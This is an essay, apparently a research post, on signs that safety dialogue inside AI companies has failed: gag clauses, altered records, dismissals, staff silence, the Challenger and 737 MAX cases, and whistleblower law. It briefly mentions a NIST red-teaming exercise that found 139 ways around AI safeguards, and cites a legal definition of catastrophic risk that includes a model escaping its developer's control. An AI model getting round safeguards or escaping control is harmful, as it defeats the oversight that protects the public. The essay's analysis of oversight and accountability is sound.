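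Google responded internally on 30 October, when an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its terms for new employees, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that the company said it had always encouraged open discussion of safety.

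| | Criticising Google while employed | Criticising Google after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New employees on the updated terms | Still restricted | No longer restricted by this clause |
| Current staff with the old clause | Still restricted | Forbidden by the contract; Google says it will not enforce this |
| Former staff with the old clause | Does not apply | Forbidden by the contract; Google says it will not enforce this |

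Staff want the clause removed from existing contracts as well, but by early November Google had not said whether it would amend them, and no later change is publicly known. British law already voids such a clause so far as it would stop a protected disclosure, but someone thinking of criticising a former employer may not know whether the criticism qualifies. One staff member told the Post that if Google cannot enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

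That may be unfair to Google. Companies reuse standard contracts for years without anyone thinking hard about each line, and employers have a legitimate interest in stopping former employees from spreading malicious falsehoods. But a lifetime ban on all criticism goes much further than that interest requires, and Google now seems to accept this for new employees.

The clause may have silenced fewer people than its wording suggests. Some DeepMind staff learned about it only in October, so it cannot have kept them quiet before then. At OpenAI, by contrast, departing employees faced the choice while deciding what to say, with their own money at stake. But now that DeepMind's staff know about the clause, it could have more effect than it did when few of them had read it, unless they trust Google's promise.

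A non-disparagement clause could also influence what people say when they do speak. A researcher who has promised never to criticise her employer can still write that the whole industry is moving too fast. I know of no sign that Chughtai or Engels chose their words for this reason, and whether either had signed such a clause is not public. But when someone leaves a company that uses these clauses and criticises only the industry, we should be slower to conclude that she had no complaint about the company.

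An internal message promising not to enforce a contract gives her limited protection. A later executive could decide to enforce it, and someone who left years ago may never have seen the message. Google could settle the matter by writing to everyone who signed the old clause and releasing them from it, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees within a week of the Vox report.

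## Altered, missing and withheld records

A former employee who is free to criticise her company may still be unable to prove what happened, because the company keeps the records. If Dana writes that she sent the head of research her results on 3 March and never got a reply, someone has to check the company's files to verify this, and that won't settle the dispute if she suspects that somebody has since changed them.

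Dana and the head of research can agree that the model gave nine dangerous answers in 3,000 attempts but disagree about whether that is too many for a launch, and one of them may persuade the other. But if her copy of her report lists nine and his lists three, they first have to find out which figure is right, and for that they need a record they both trust.

### Five things that can happen to a test result

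People who accuse a company of "burying" a result like Dana's might mean any of these:

| | What happens to Dana's result | Possible good reason | What an investigator might find later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing it | Someone edits nine to three | Six of the answers turned out to be harmless | An earlier version, if anyone kept one |
| Deleting it | Someone erases the report and the test data | Privacy law required it | Backups, or messages that mention the report |
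| Never writing it down | Dana tells her manager in person, or never runs the test | The result was too uncertain to be useful | What people remember |
| Withholding it lawfully | The company keeps the report but won't show it to outsiders | It contains legal advice, a trade secret or instructions for a weapon | The whole report, if a court orders its release |
| Using self-erasing messages | Dana sends the result in a chat that deletes itself after a week | A thief who steals her phone can't read it | Perhaps only that the chat took place |

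A court or an auditor can still read a report that a company has withheld, but not one that Dana never wrote. The same problem arises when the reasons for a dismissal are never written down. Mikita Balesni and OpenAI disagree about why the company dismissed him, and if it gave him nothing in writing, as he says, outsiders have only the two accounts.

### Research on children in virtual reality

Some of the most detailed public allegations about altered safety research concern Meta's work on social media and virtual-reality headsets. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had softened reports, erased findings and destroyed recordings and notes (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He says these practices followed Frances Haugen's 2021 disclosures about how Meta's products affected teenagers.

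In one interview, a teenage boy in Germany said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger sibling through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn says that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's specific allegations, according to PBS (2025).

Another allegation concerns a survey in which 44% of headset users reported harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm in virtual reality had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says a Meta lawyer then told him to remove every question about emotional or psychological harm. He writes in his answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), that when he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

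If he is right, removing the questions may have done more lasting damage than deleting the recording. The interviewers could still remember what the boy said, but without those questions later surveys could not measure changes in women's distress.

Meta's spokesperson said critics had "stitched together" the claims to fit a "predetermined and false narrative". She said privacy rules require companies to delete information they collect from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Meta also said that its lawyers never edit results and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

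Sattizahn replies that the researchers did not interview the younger child or collect identifying details, and that the mother consented during the interview. He is not a lawyer, and European privacy law protects teenagers and adults too, so Meta may have had other legal reasons for caution. But if the mother consented on the recording, Meta may have deleted the best evidence of her consent. The privacy rules also do not explain the missing survey questions, and the number of approved studies is weak evidence of what lawyers did to each one.

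Sattizahn and five other current and former employees gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, testified beside him. Sattizahn told the senators that company lawyers had threatened both their jobs (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2025). Eight days later, senators from both parties asked Mark Zuckerberg for Meta's internal research on under-age users (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025). A Senate hearing does not establish whether testimony is true, and the main court rulings on Meta's lawyers have concerned other research.

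### Two courts read the same four documents

In 2023 the District of Columbia sued Meta over the effects of its platforms on teenagers. Meta handed over four documents as evidence, then demanded them back because they contained confidential legal advice. The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits.

Judge Yvonne Williams privately read documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 order described lawyers advising researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. According to the order, two of the documents relay advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use the passages.

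A client's communications with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not when the client uses the lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud. Williams applied this exception after finding probable cause, or reasonable grounds, to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit some form of misconduct. She wrote that she was not deciding whether it had. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

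In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn the order, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). The court held only that Williams had not made a "clear and indisputable error". The Chamber, a business lobby that had supported Meta in the appeal, described her decision as an expansion of the exception.

A federal court in California read the same four documents and came to the opposite conclusion (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). Two discussed changing a study proposal, but the researchers had not made the change. The third was about redesigning the study, and the fourth was about slides that changed after a lawyer suggested edits. Meta said it had kept the earlier versions, so the states suing it could compare them with the later ones. The court therefore found that nobody had destroyed evidence,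 and ordered Meta to hand over the earlier versions. It left room to rule differently if those versions did not exist, and noted that the law in the District of Columbia was not identical.

The two rulings disagree less about the facts than about their legal consequences. Lawyers can press researchers to change a document while the company's archive keeps the original. That may be enough for a court, which can compare the versions years later, but it doesn't help an executive who must decide from the edited version alone.

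At a trial in August 2026, the states suing Meta presented evidence that in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce the "litigation exposure risk" of Instagram's chief executive. He replied that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*.

Meta also tried to stop Sattizahn from testifying at that trial about his dealings with its lawyers. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all such testimony, though she doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. In her example, a researcher revises report A on a lawyer's advice, and the company publishes the revision as A1. The advice might stay confidential, but the researcher could still testify about what was in A (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in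 privilege fight*, 2026). By the same reasoning, Dana could tell a court that her first draft listed nine dangerous answers.

### The WhatsApp lawsuit

Another dispute at Meta was partly about whether an employee had reported false or inadequate disclosures, or only poor security. Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (Schneier, 2025) summarises his allegations that the company had deliberately left security flaws unfixed, in breach of a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and that hackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day in 2022.

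Baig says Meta dismissed him less than two months after he told Zuckerberg that he had reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors. He says Meta cited "poor performance", which he regards as a pretext, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

A federal magistrate judge dismissed the case at Meta's request in March 2026. She found that Baig had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of the commission's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, or the elements of fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The dismissal was without prejudice, so he could try again. The ruling does not show that WhatsApp was secure, or that Meta fired him for the reason it gave. An AI researcher could have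 the same difficulty, because a warning that a model is dangerous is not automatically a report of securities fraud.

### How far this applies to AI safety tests

These cases are not direct evidence about AI safety work, but AI developers have a similar reason to be careful about what they write down. An internal report that a model is dangerous could help someone sue its developer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* in the Meta case cites a guide for company lawyers on avoiding the "Internal Document from Hell". Some such advice is sensible, because a researcher who writes "this will kill people" when she means "this failed one test" will mislead her colleagues as well as a jury.

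Staff can often repeat a test of an AI model, whereas nobody can go back to that interview in Germany. If the company keeps the model and the questions, another team can make Dana's 3,000 attempts again. The second count will probably differ because the model's answers vary. If the true rate is nine in 3,000, a repeat will produce between four and 15 dangerous answers about 96% of the time. Repeating the test could therefore expose a large alteration, but it would be little help in detecting whether somebody had changed nine to seven.

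There seems to be no proven case of a frontier AI developer altering its safety test results, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders rarely see the original results. The better-known complaints are about how well companies test. In July 2024, three anonymous OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the process had been stressful, as Ayag reports in *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. If the employees were right, OpenAI may be missing results that longer tests would have produced, but that is different from altering the results it had.

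Testing by an outside body does not guarantee that the public will see the results, because governments can withhold them too. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, in a testing exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The agency never published the finished report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter told Wired that the agency wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and the agency declined to comment.

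### A review with no published report

In December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Sam Altman's removal. According to OpenAI, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In a short summary of the review published the following March, OpenAI said that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board had led to his dismissal, as Fortune (2024) reported. It also said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

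Readers can't check these conclusions without knowing what evidence the lawyers found and how they weighed it. Readers can't tell, for instance, how WilmerHale assessed the seventy pages of messages that Ilya Sutskever had collected.

The New Yorker later reported that the review had produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. If so, OpenAI has no full report to withhold. A company can have respectable reasons for asking lawyers to report in person. Witnesses may speak more freely, and people suing the company have one fewer document to demand. But a director who joins later, as Paul Christiano did in 2026, has no full account to read. The public learned much of what it knows about the dispute from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, more than two years after the events.

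### Making records harder to change

The simplest protection is to decide before a test what result will count as dangerous. Suppose the head of research can choose among five ways of scoring Dana's test, and each has a 20% chance of making an unsafe model pass. If he picks one in advance, the chance of a false pass is 20%. If he sees all five scores first and picks the most favourable, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even though he hasn't altered any data. This assumes the methods make their mistakes independently. In practice their mistakes overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller.

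The company should also keep dated versions of each result, with a reason for every change. Anyone can then see whether the count of harmful answers fell from nine to three because a second tester found six of them harmless or because a lawyer was worried. A tamper-evident log makes these versions harder to falsify. Each entry contains a fingerprint, which is a number calculated from the entry's contents, and the fingerprint of the previous entry.

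Here is a toy version that records only the number of dangerous answers. To get an entry's fingerprint, multiply the number it carries by seven, add the result, and keep the last two digits:

| Entry | Dangerous answers | Fingerprint carried from the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 7 × 4 + 9 = 37 |
| 3 | 2 | 37 | 7 × 37 + 2 = 261, so 61 |

Suppose somebody changes the nine in entry two to a one. The entry's fingerprint becomes 7 × 4 + 1 = 29, which no longer matches the 37 recorded in entry three. They could replace the 37 with 29, but that would change entry three's own fingerprint from 61 to 5. An outside evaluator or a board member who has written down the 61 could still detect the change. If nobody outside has a copy, the culprit can rewrite the rest of the log and leave no mismatch.

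The toy formula is easy to cheat, since changing 9 to 109 still gives 37. Real logs use cryptographic hash functions, which make it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

No formula can detect a result that was never entered. If Dana ran another test between the second and third entries and her manager told her not to record it, all the fingerprints would still match. The company can reduce this problem by recording each test before anyone runs it, with a date when the result is due. Readers of the log could then see that a result is missing, although an unplanned test could still go unrecorded. The log would also preserve a false result if someone entered one.

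A signed dissent addresses a misleading conclusion drawn from accurate results. If the final report calls nine dangerous answers acceptable, Dana could attach a dated page explaining why she disagrees, and the company would have to send it to everyone who receives the report. The executive could still approve the launch, but he could not later claim that the testers had all agreed. But signing identifies her to people who might resent her objection, so staff also need a confidential way to dissent.

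The law gives records some protection once a lawsuit begins or is reasonably foreseeable. According to Berman, a California lawyer may not advise a client to destroy evidence or alter it unlawfully, and falsifying evidence is a crime. Federal courts can sanction a party that loses electronic records it should have kept, but only if it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and they can't be restored or replaced. Anyone who expects a lawsuit should therefore turn off automatic deletion for relevant chats.

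These duties apply to evidence that already exists, and they do not require a company to run a test or record what an employee said in a meeting. A company that fears lawsuits may even respond by writing less. A safety framework can go further than the law by requiring a written result for every planned test and a written explanation for every cancelled one.

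## What the signs show when taken together

All the signs described so far can also appear at a company where staff and leadership still settle disputes by talking. Researchers resign from well-run companies, and those companies sometimes dismiss people or correct a report. To judge whether a sign is evidence that dialogue has failed, we should compare how often it would appear if dialogue had failed with how often it would appear if dialogue were working. If the two rates are about the same, we learn almost nothing from the sign, even if it looks alarming.

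### What each sign is worth

Nobody has measured these frequencies at AI developers, so we can only estimate them. Resignations and single unanswered messages are common everywhere, so they are weak evidence that dialogue has failed. A detailed account of an ignored warning, like Alex Turner's, is much stronger evidence.

Staff may appeal to outsiders whether or not dialogue inside the company has failed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", so signing it was little evidence that staff could no longer talk to their employers. By contrast, a company where dialogue works should rarely dismiss people without explanation after they raise concerns, and should almost never change a test result to hide a danger.

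| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would rule it out | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered concerns | The manager was busy, or replied in person | The manager also ignores a reminder that asks only for a decision | Staff; the board if someone tells it |
| Lost standing | An ordinary reorganisation, or a shortage affecting everyone | Other teams kept their resources and nobody took over the work | Staff; the board if it asks; the public sees only the reorganisation |
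| Appeals outside | Only a government or the whole industry could act | Messages show that someone inside could have acted and gave no reasons | Usually the public |
| Dismissals | The employee broke a rule that the company applies to everyone | Others did the same and kept their jobs | The public sees the dismissal; only insiders can compare cases |
| Resignations | A better offer, tiredness or dislike of the industry | The company's files confirm a specific account of ignored warnings | The public, if the person speaks |
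| Altered records | Someone corrected a mistake or followed privacy law | An earlier version exists and nobody can justify the change | Staff who saw the original; the board if it gets both versions |
| Silence | Nobody has an objection | Staff report concerns anonymously that they did not raise in meetings | Colleagues in private; the board if it asks the right people |

The public mostly sees resignations, appeals and dismissals. A director could learn much more by asking for a team's unanswered messages or both versions of a report, but would have to know that they existed.

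### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that dialogue has failed at Dana's company. Then one of Dana's colleagues resigns. The outsider guesses that such a resignation would happen at 30% of companies where dialogue has failed and at 20% of those where it has worked, so it is 1.5 times as likely where dialogue has failed.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies, dialogue has failed at 20 and works at the other 80. The resignation occurs at six of the 20 and at 16 of the 80. So dialogue has failed at six of the 22 companies with a resignation, or about 27%.

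Next, the company dismisses two people who had raised concerns and does not explain why. The outsider thinks this would happen at 40% of companies with failed dialogue and 10% of the others, so it is four times as likely when dialogue has failed. Of the six companies still in the example where dialogue has failed, an average of 2.4 would do this, compared with 1.6 of the 16 where it works. The chance that dialogue has failed is now 2.4 out of 4, or 60%.

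The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20% chance of failure means odds of 0.25 to 1, and

0.25 × 1.5 × 4 = 1.5,

which is 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

The answer depends heavily on the guesses. Someone who started at 5% would end at 24% after the same two events. Someone who started at 20% but thought the dismissals were only twice as likely if dialogue had failed than if it hadn't would end at 43%. So two reasonable people can see the same news and disagree about whether dialogue has probably failed.

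The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the company had dismissed no critics, the outsider's estimate would have fallen from 27% back to 20%. But unexplained dismissals of critics are probably much rarer than the example assumes. If the frequencies were 4% and 1%, a dismissal would be just as strong a sign, but its absence would leave the estimate at about 27%. So we should not be very reassured if a company has never fired a safety researcher.

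### Several signs with one cause

We can multiply the numbers like this only if the signs are independent within each kind of company, meaning that seeing one doesn't make another more likely. Suppose three of Dana's colleagues resign instead of one. If we multiply by 1.5 three times, the chance of failed dialogue rises from 20% to 46%. But if the three always planned to stay or leave together, because they want to keep working for the same manager, their departure is one event, still with a 30% chance if dialogue has failed and a 20% chance otherwise. The chance of failed dialogue is then still 27%, as it was with one resignation.

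OpenAI's dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang should likewise count as roughly one sign, because all three came out of the same leak investigation. The end of the Superalignment team was partly a result of its leaders' resignations, so it adds less evidence than it would have if they had stayed. News stories can overlap too. Several relayed the same Wall Street Journal report about Google's responsibility team.

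An ignored warning in January and an edited test report in June would be closer to independent signs if they involved different executives. We should still check whether both executives were following the same instruction.

### Silence

Silence is the easiest sign to miss, because a team that has given up objecting can look like a team that agrees. In *Organizational silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken argued that employees in many organisations widely withhold information about possible problems. They treated this silence as a property of the whole organisation because people learn from each other whether speaking up is worthwhile.

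Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* describes how this happens. Managers who feel threatened by criticism avoid asking for it, or ask only people likely to agree with them. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. Top managers then hear few objections and may take this as a sign of consensus and success.

Employees may be wrong about the danger of speaking up. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, someone objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues assume she missed it because she objected, and as the story spreads, more of them decide to keep quiet.

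Futility may do more than fear to keep employees silent. Among 439 full-time employees in a 2009 American survey, 26% said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20% because they feared personal consequences, according to an article by the management researcher James Detert and his colleagues that BusinessDay republished. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes Detert and Ethan Burris as finding that, at a large multinational, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for withholding ideas from a direct boss.

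In another study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees and found that futility, the belief that speaking up would make no difference, was only the third most common reason for silence, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The ranking depends partly on how researchers group the reasons, because dividing fear into several reasons makes futility look more important.

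Some people keep quiet without feeling either hopeless or especially afraid. In four studies of beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate, Detert and Edmondson (2011, *Implicit Voice Theories*) found that people withheld even suggestions meant to help the company. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports that objecting can feel out of place. A manager who asks Dana's team whether anyone is afraid could get an honest "no" from a tester who would never contradict the head of research in front of others.

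After OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Wang wrote that anyone there who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why", KJZZ reports. OpenAI disputes this. But if staff do not know what the three did wrong, they cannot easily tell which behaviour is safe, so the company's failure to explain its accusation could frighten them even if the accusation is true.

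In October thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dispute. They may have been afraid, or they may have been sensibly reluctant to discuss a personnel matter whose facts they did not know. Their silence about the dismissals would be less worrying if they were still objecting to launches as often as before.

A company can check for this by counting objections. Suppose Dana's team has raised about four a month for a year. If objections arrive independently at that rate, the chance of a month with none is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. There may be a good reason for a month without objections, such as no model being close to launch. But if the team was testing a new model and still raised nothing, someone should ask its members privately whether they really found no problems.

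### What surveys of AI staff can add

An October 2026 poll by the Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in a meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist, and 40% feared losing equity.

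The survey is weak evidence about safety disputes at OpenAI or Google. Its sample size and response rate are unclear, and "AI workers" could include many people who have never tested an advanced model. The question also covered doubts about accuracy, which may have nothing to do with danger. A tester who usually spoke up but stayed quiet once would count among the 82%.

Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 employees in a range of industries, and 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. So even if the Movchan poll is accurate, it doesn't show that AI companies are worse than others.

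AIWI, the whistleblower nonprofit, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they know about. The survey is anonymous, so AIWI includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. No results seem to be public yet. People with a grievance may be more likely to take part, and the survey will not compare companies.

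Reviews of company documents can't replace surveys like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture because the framework mentioned a policy for raising concerns but guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. That is a fair criticism of the document, but a written policy doesn't show whether staff speak freely in practice.

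*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees interviewed by outside reviewers may also censor themselves because they own shares or fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends private interviews and clear instructions about what staff may say. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often staff use internal channels and what happens to their reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. If a developer with thousands of employees reported no safety concerns in a year, some of them would probably have had concerns that they didn't raise through these channels.

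### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints, and wanted to wait for at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told the vice president of engineering to put on his management hat. The managers voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation.

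When Thiokol returned to the call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers had been warning their managers for months. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote that a failed joint could cost lives. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals, but in October a team member complained of constant delays in a memo that began "HELP!" Boisjoly and a colleague also objected while the managers were conferring, and stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the argument.

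The sociologist Diane Vaughan is more sympathetic to the managers in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that they followed their usual rules and had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal. The engineers' temperature data were also incomplete. By this account, the engineers were heard and overruled. But they had to prove that launching was dangerous, whereas NASA normally expected a contractor to show that it was safe. With incomplete data, that reversal could decide the outcome.

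### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. A Boeing engineer had asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and Boeing kept the design.

Boeing also had some evidence that employees were keeping quiet. Some of its employees approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee.

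In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, recommended stopping production because tired workers were making mistakes. The head of the 737 programme met him but kept the factory running, and Pierson retired in August. After the first crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and then to its board. His warnings were about the factory, but investigators mainly blamed the design of MCAS and the crews' lack of information about it, so he did not predict what went wrong.

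The regulator also lacked information it needed. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. In 2022, a jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

| Sign | Challenger | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered or poorly answered concerns | Before | Before |
| Lost standing | The seal team lacked support before; Boisjoly said Thiokol sidelined him after he testified | No clear case before |
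| Appeals outside the company | After | Mostly after the second crash |
| Dismissal of a critic | No prominent case before | No prominent case before |
| Public resignation | None before | None before; Pierson retired quietly |
| Altered or withheld information | Senior NASA officials did not hear about the objections | Boeing's pilots misled the regulator before the crashes |
| Silence | Before, on the final call | Before, in the company's survey |

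Before each accident, the useful signs were inside the organisations. A journalist watching for resignations and dismissals would have found little to report. Someone who read the seal team's memos or Boeing's survey could have seen a problem with dialogue, though not necessarily that a shuttle or an airliner was about to crash.

### Why two disasters are not enough

We know about these memos because people died and investigators searched for them. Suppose a project employs 500 engineers, and each has a 1% chance of writing an alarming memo in a given year. The chance of at least one such memo that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Investigators would almost always find a warning after an accident, even at a company that handled warnings well. The company's reply to the memo is therefore better evidence of how it handled warnings than the memo itself.

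NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last one without losing a crew, even though several had O-ring damage. To know how reliably these signs predict disaster, we would also need to study launches and aircraft programmes that went well. Some of them probably had delayed safety teams and nervous staff too.

Collections of whistleblower cases have a different bias. AIWI looked at six named AI whistleblowers and found that all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that the company had changed something in every case. This may overstate how often complaints lead to change, because people whose complaints achieved nothing may never have become known.

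Open quarrelling is easy to misread for a similar reason. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, one colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Six people told the newspaper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. Sam Altman told staff at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. This gave staff an answer they could argue with, although he did not promise that OpenAI would slow down alone.

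By November, some of that argument had become bitter. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies described a dispute over whether unreleased models could ever be safe enough to release. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had become out of touch with the danger. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

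Employees who complain to a reporter may have given up on their executives, or may still be arguing with them that same week. We could learn more from whether the internal debate continues. If it does, and executives keep giving reasons and sometimes change their plans, dialogue is probably still working. It would be more worrying if the debate stopped while the models were as hard to control as before.

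## What outsiders can do when dialogue has failed

When people inside a company can no longer settle a safety dispute, outsiders can protect the person who raised the concern, check whether she is right, or change the company's decision. Few can do all three. If a manager fired an employee for warning that a model was dangerous, a court could compensate her, but it would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous. An outside evaluator could repeat any tests she had run but could not stop the model's launch. An attorney general might persuade a judge to stop it, but someone would first have to provide the evidence.

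### What whistleblower laws protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Dana would qualify, but an engineer who came across a danger by chance probably would not.

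A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

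The second is that the company has broken the act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking the framework can also break the law. An employee who reasonably thought OpenAI had misapplied its framework to GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore have claimed protection.

She could have reported this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her boss, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and evaluators such as METR are not on the list. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with directors every quarter. OpenAI's published policy, by comparison, sets no timetable for safety concerns.

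An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She has to show that her report contributed to what happened to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. For example, if she had also copied test results to her laptop, the company would need strong evidence that it had dismissed other people for doing so.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Under the act's original timetable, this applies from 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learned of a breach through their work. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. The feedback must include the reasons for whatever the company did, which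 comes close to the reasoned answer that working dialogue requires.

Under the EU's whistleblower directive, an employee can go straight to a regulator. She can also go public if the regulator takes no appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. If her employer then harms her, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. But the directive works through each member state's national law, and a researcher in San Francisco might find it hard to use.

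The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, which include crimes, other breaches of law, and dangers to health and safety, according to IBTimes UK. Workers normally tell their employer or a designated regulator, and must meet stricter conditions to be protected if they tell a journalist. The act does not require most employers to run a reporting channel or reply to disclosures. Dismissing a worker mainly for making a protected disclosure is automatically unfair, and compensation has no upper limit.

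Section 43J of the same act cancels any contract term to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore could not lawfully have stopped Andreas Kirsch from making such a disclosure. But the section would not help someone who only wanted to write that Google had treated its researchers badly.

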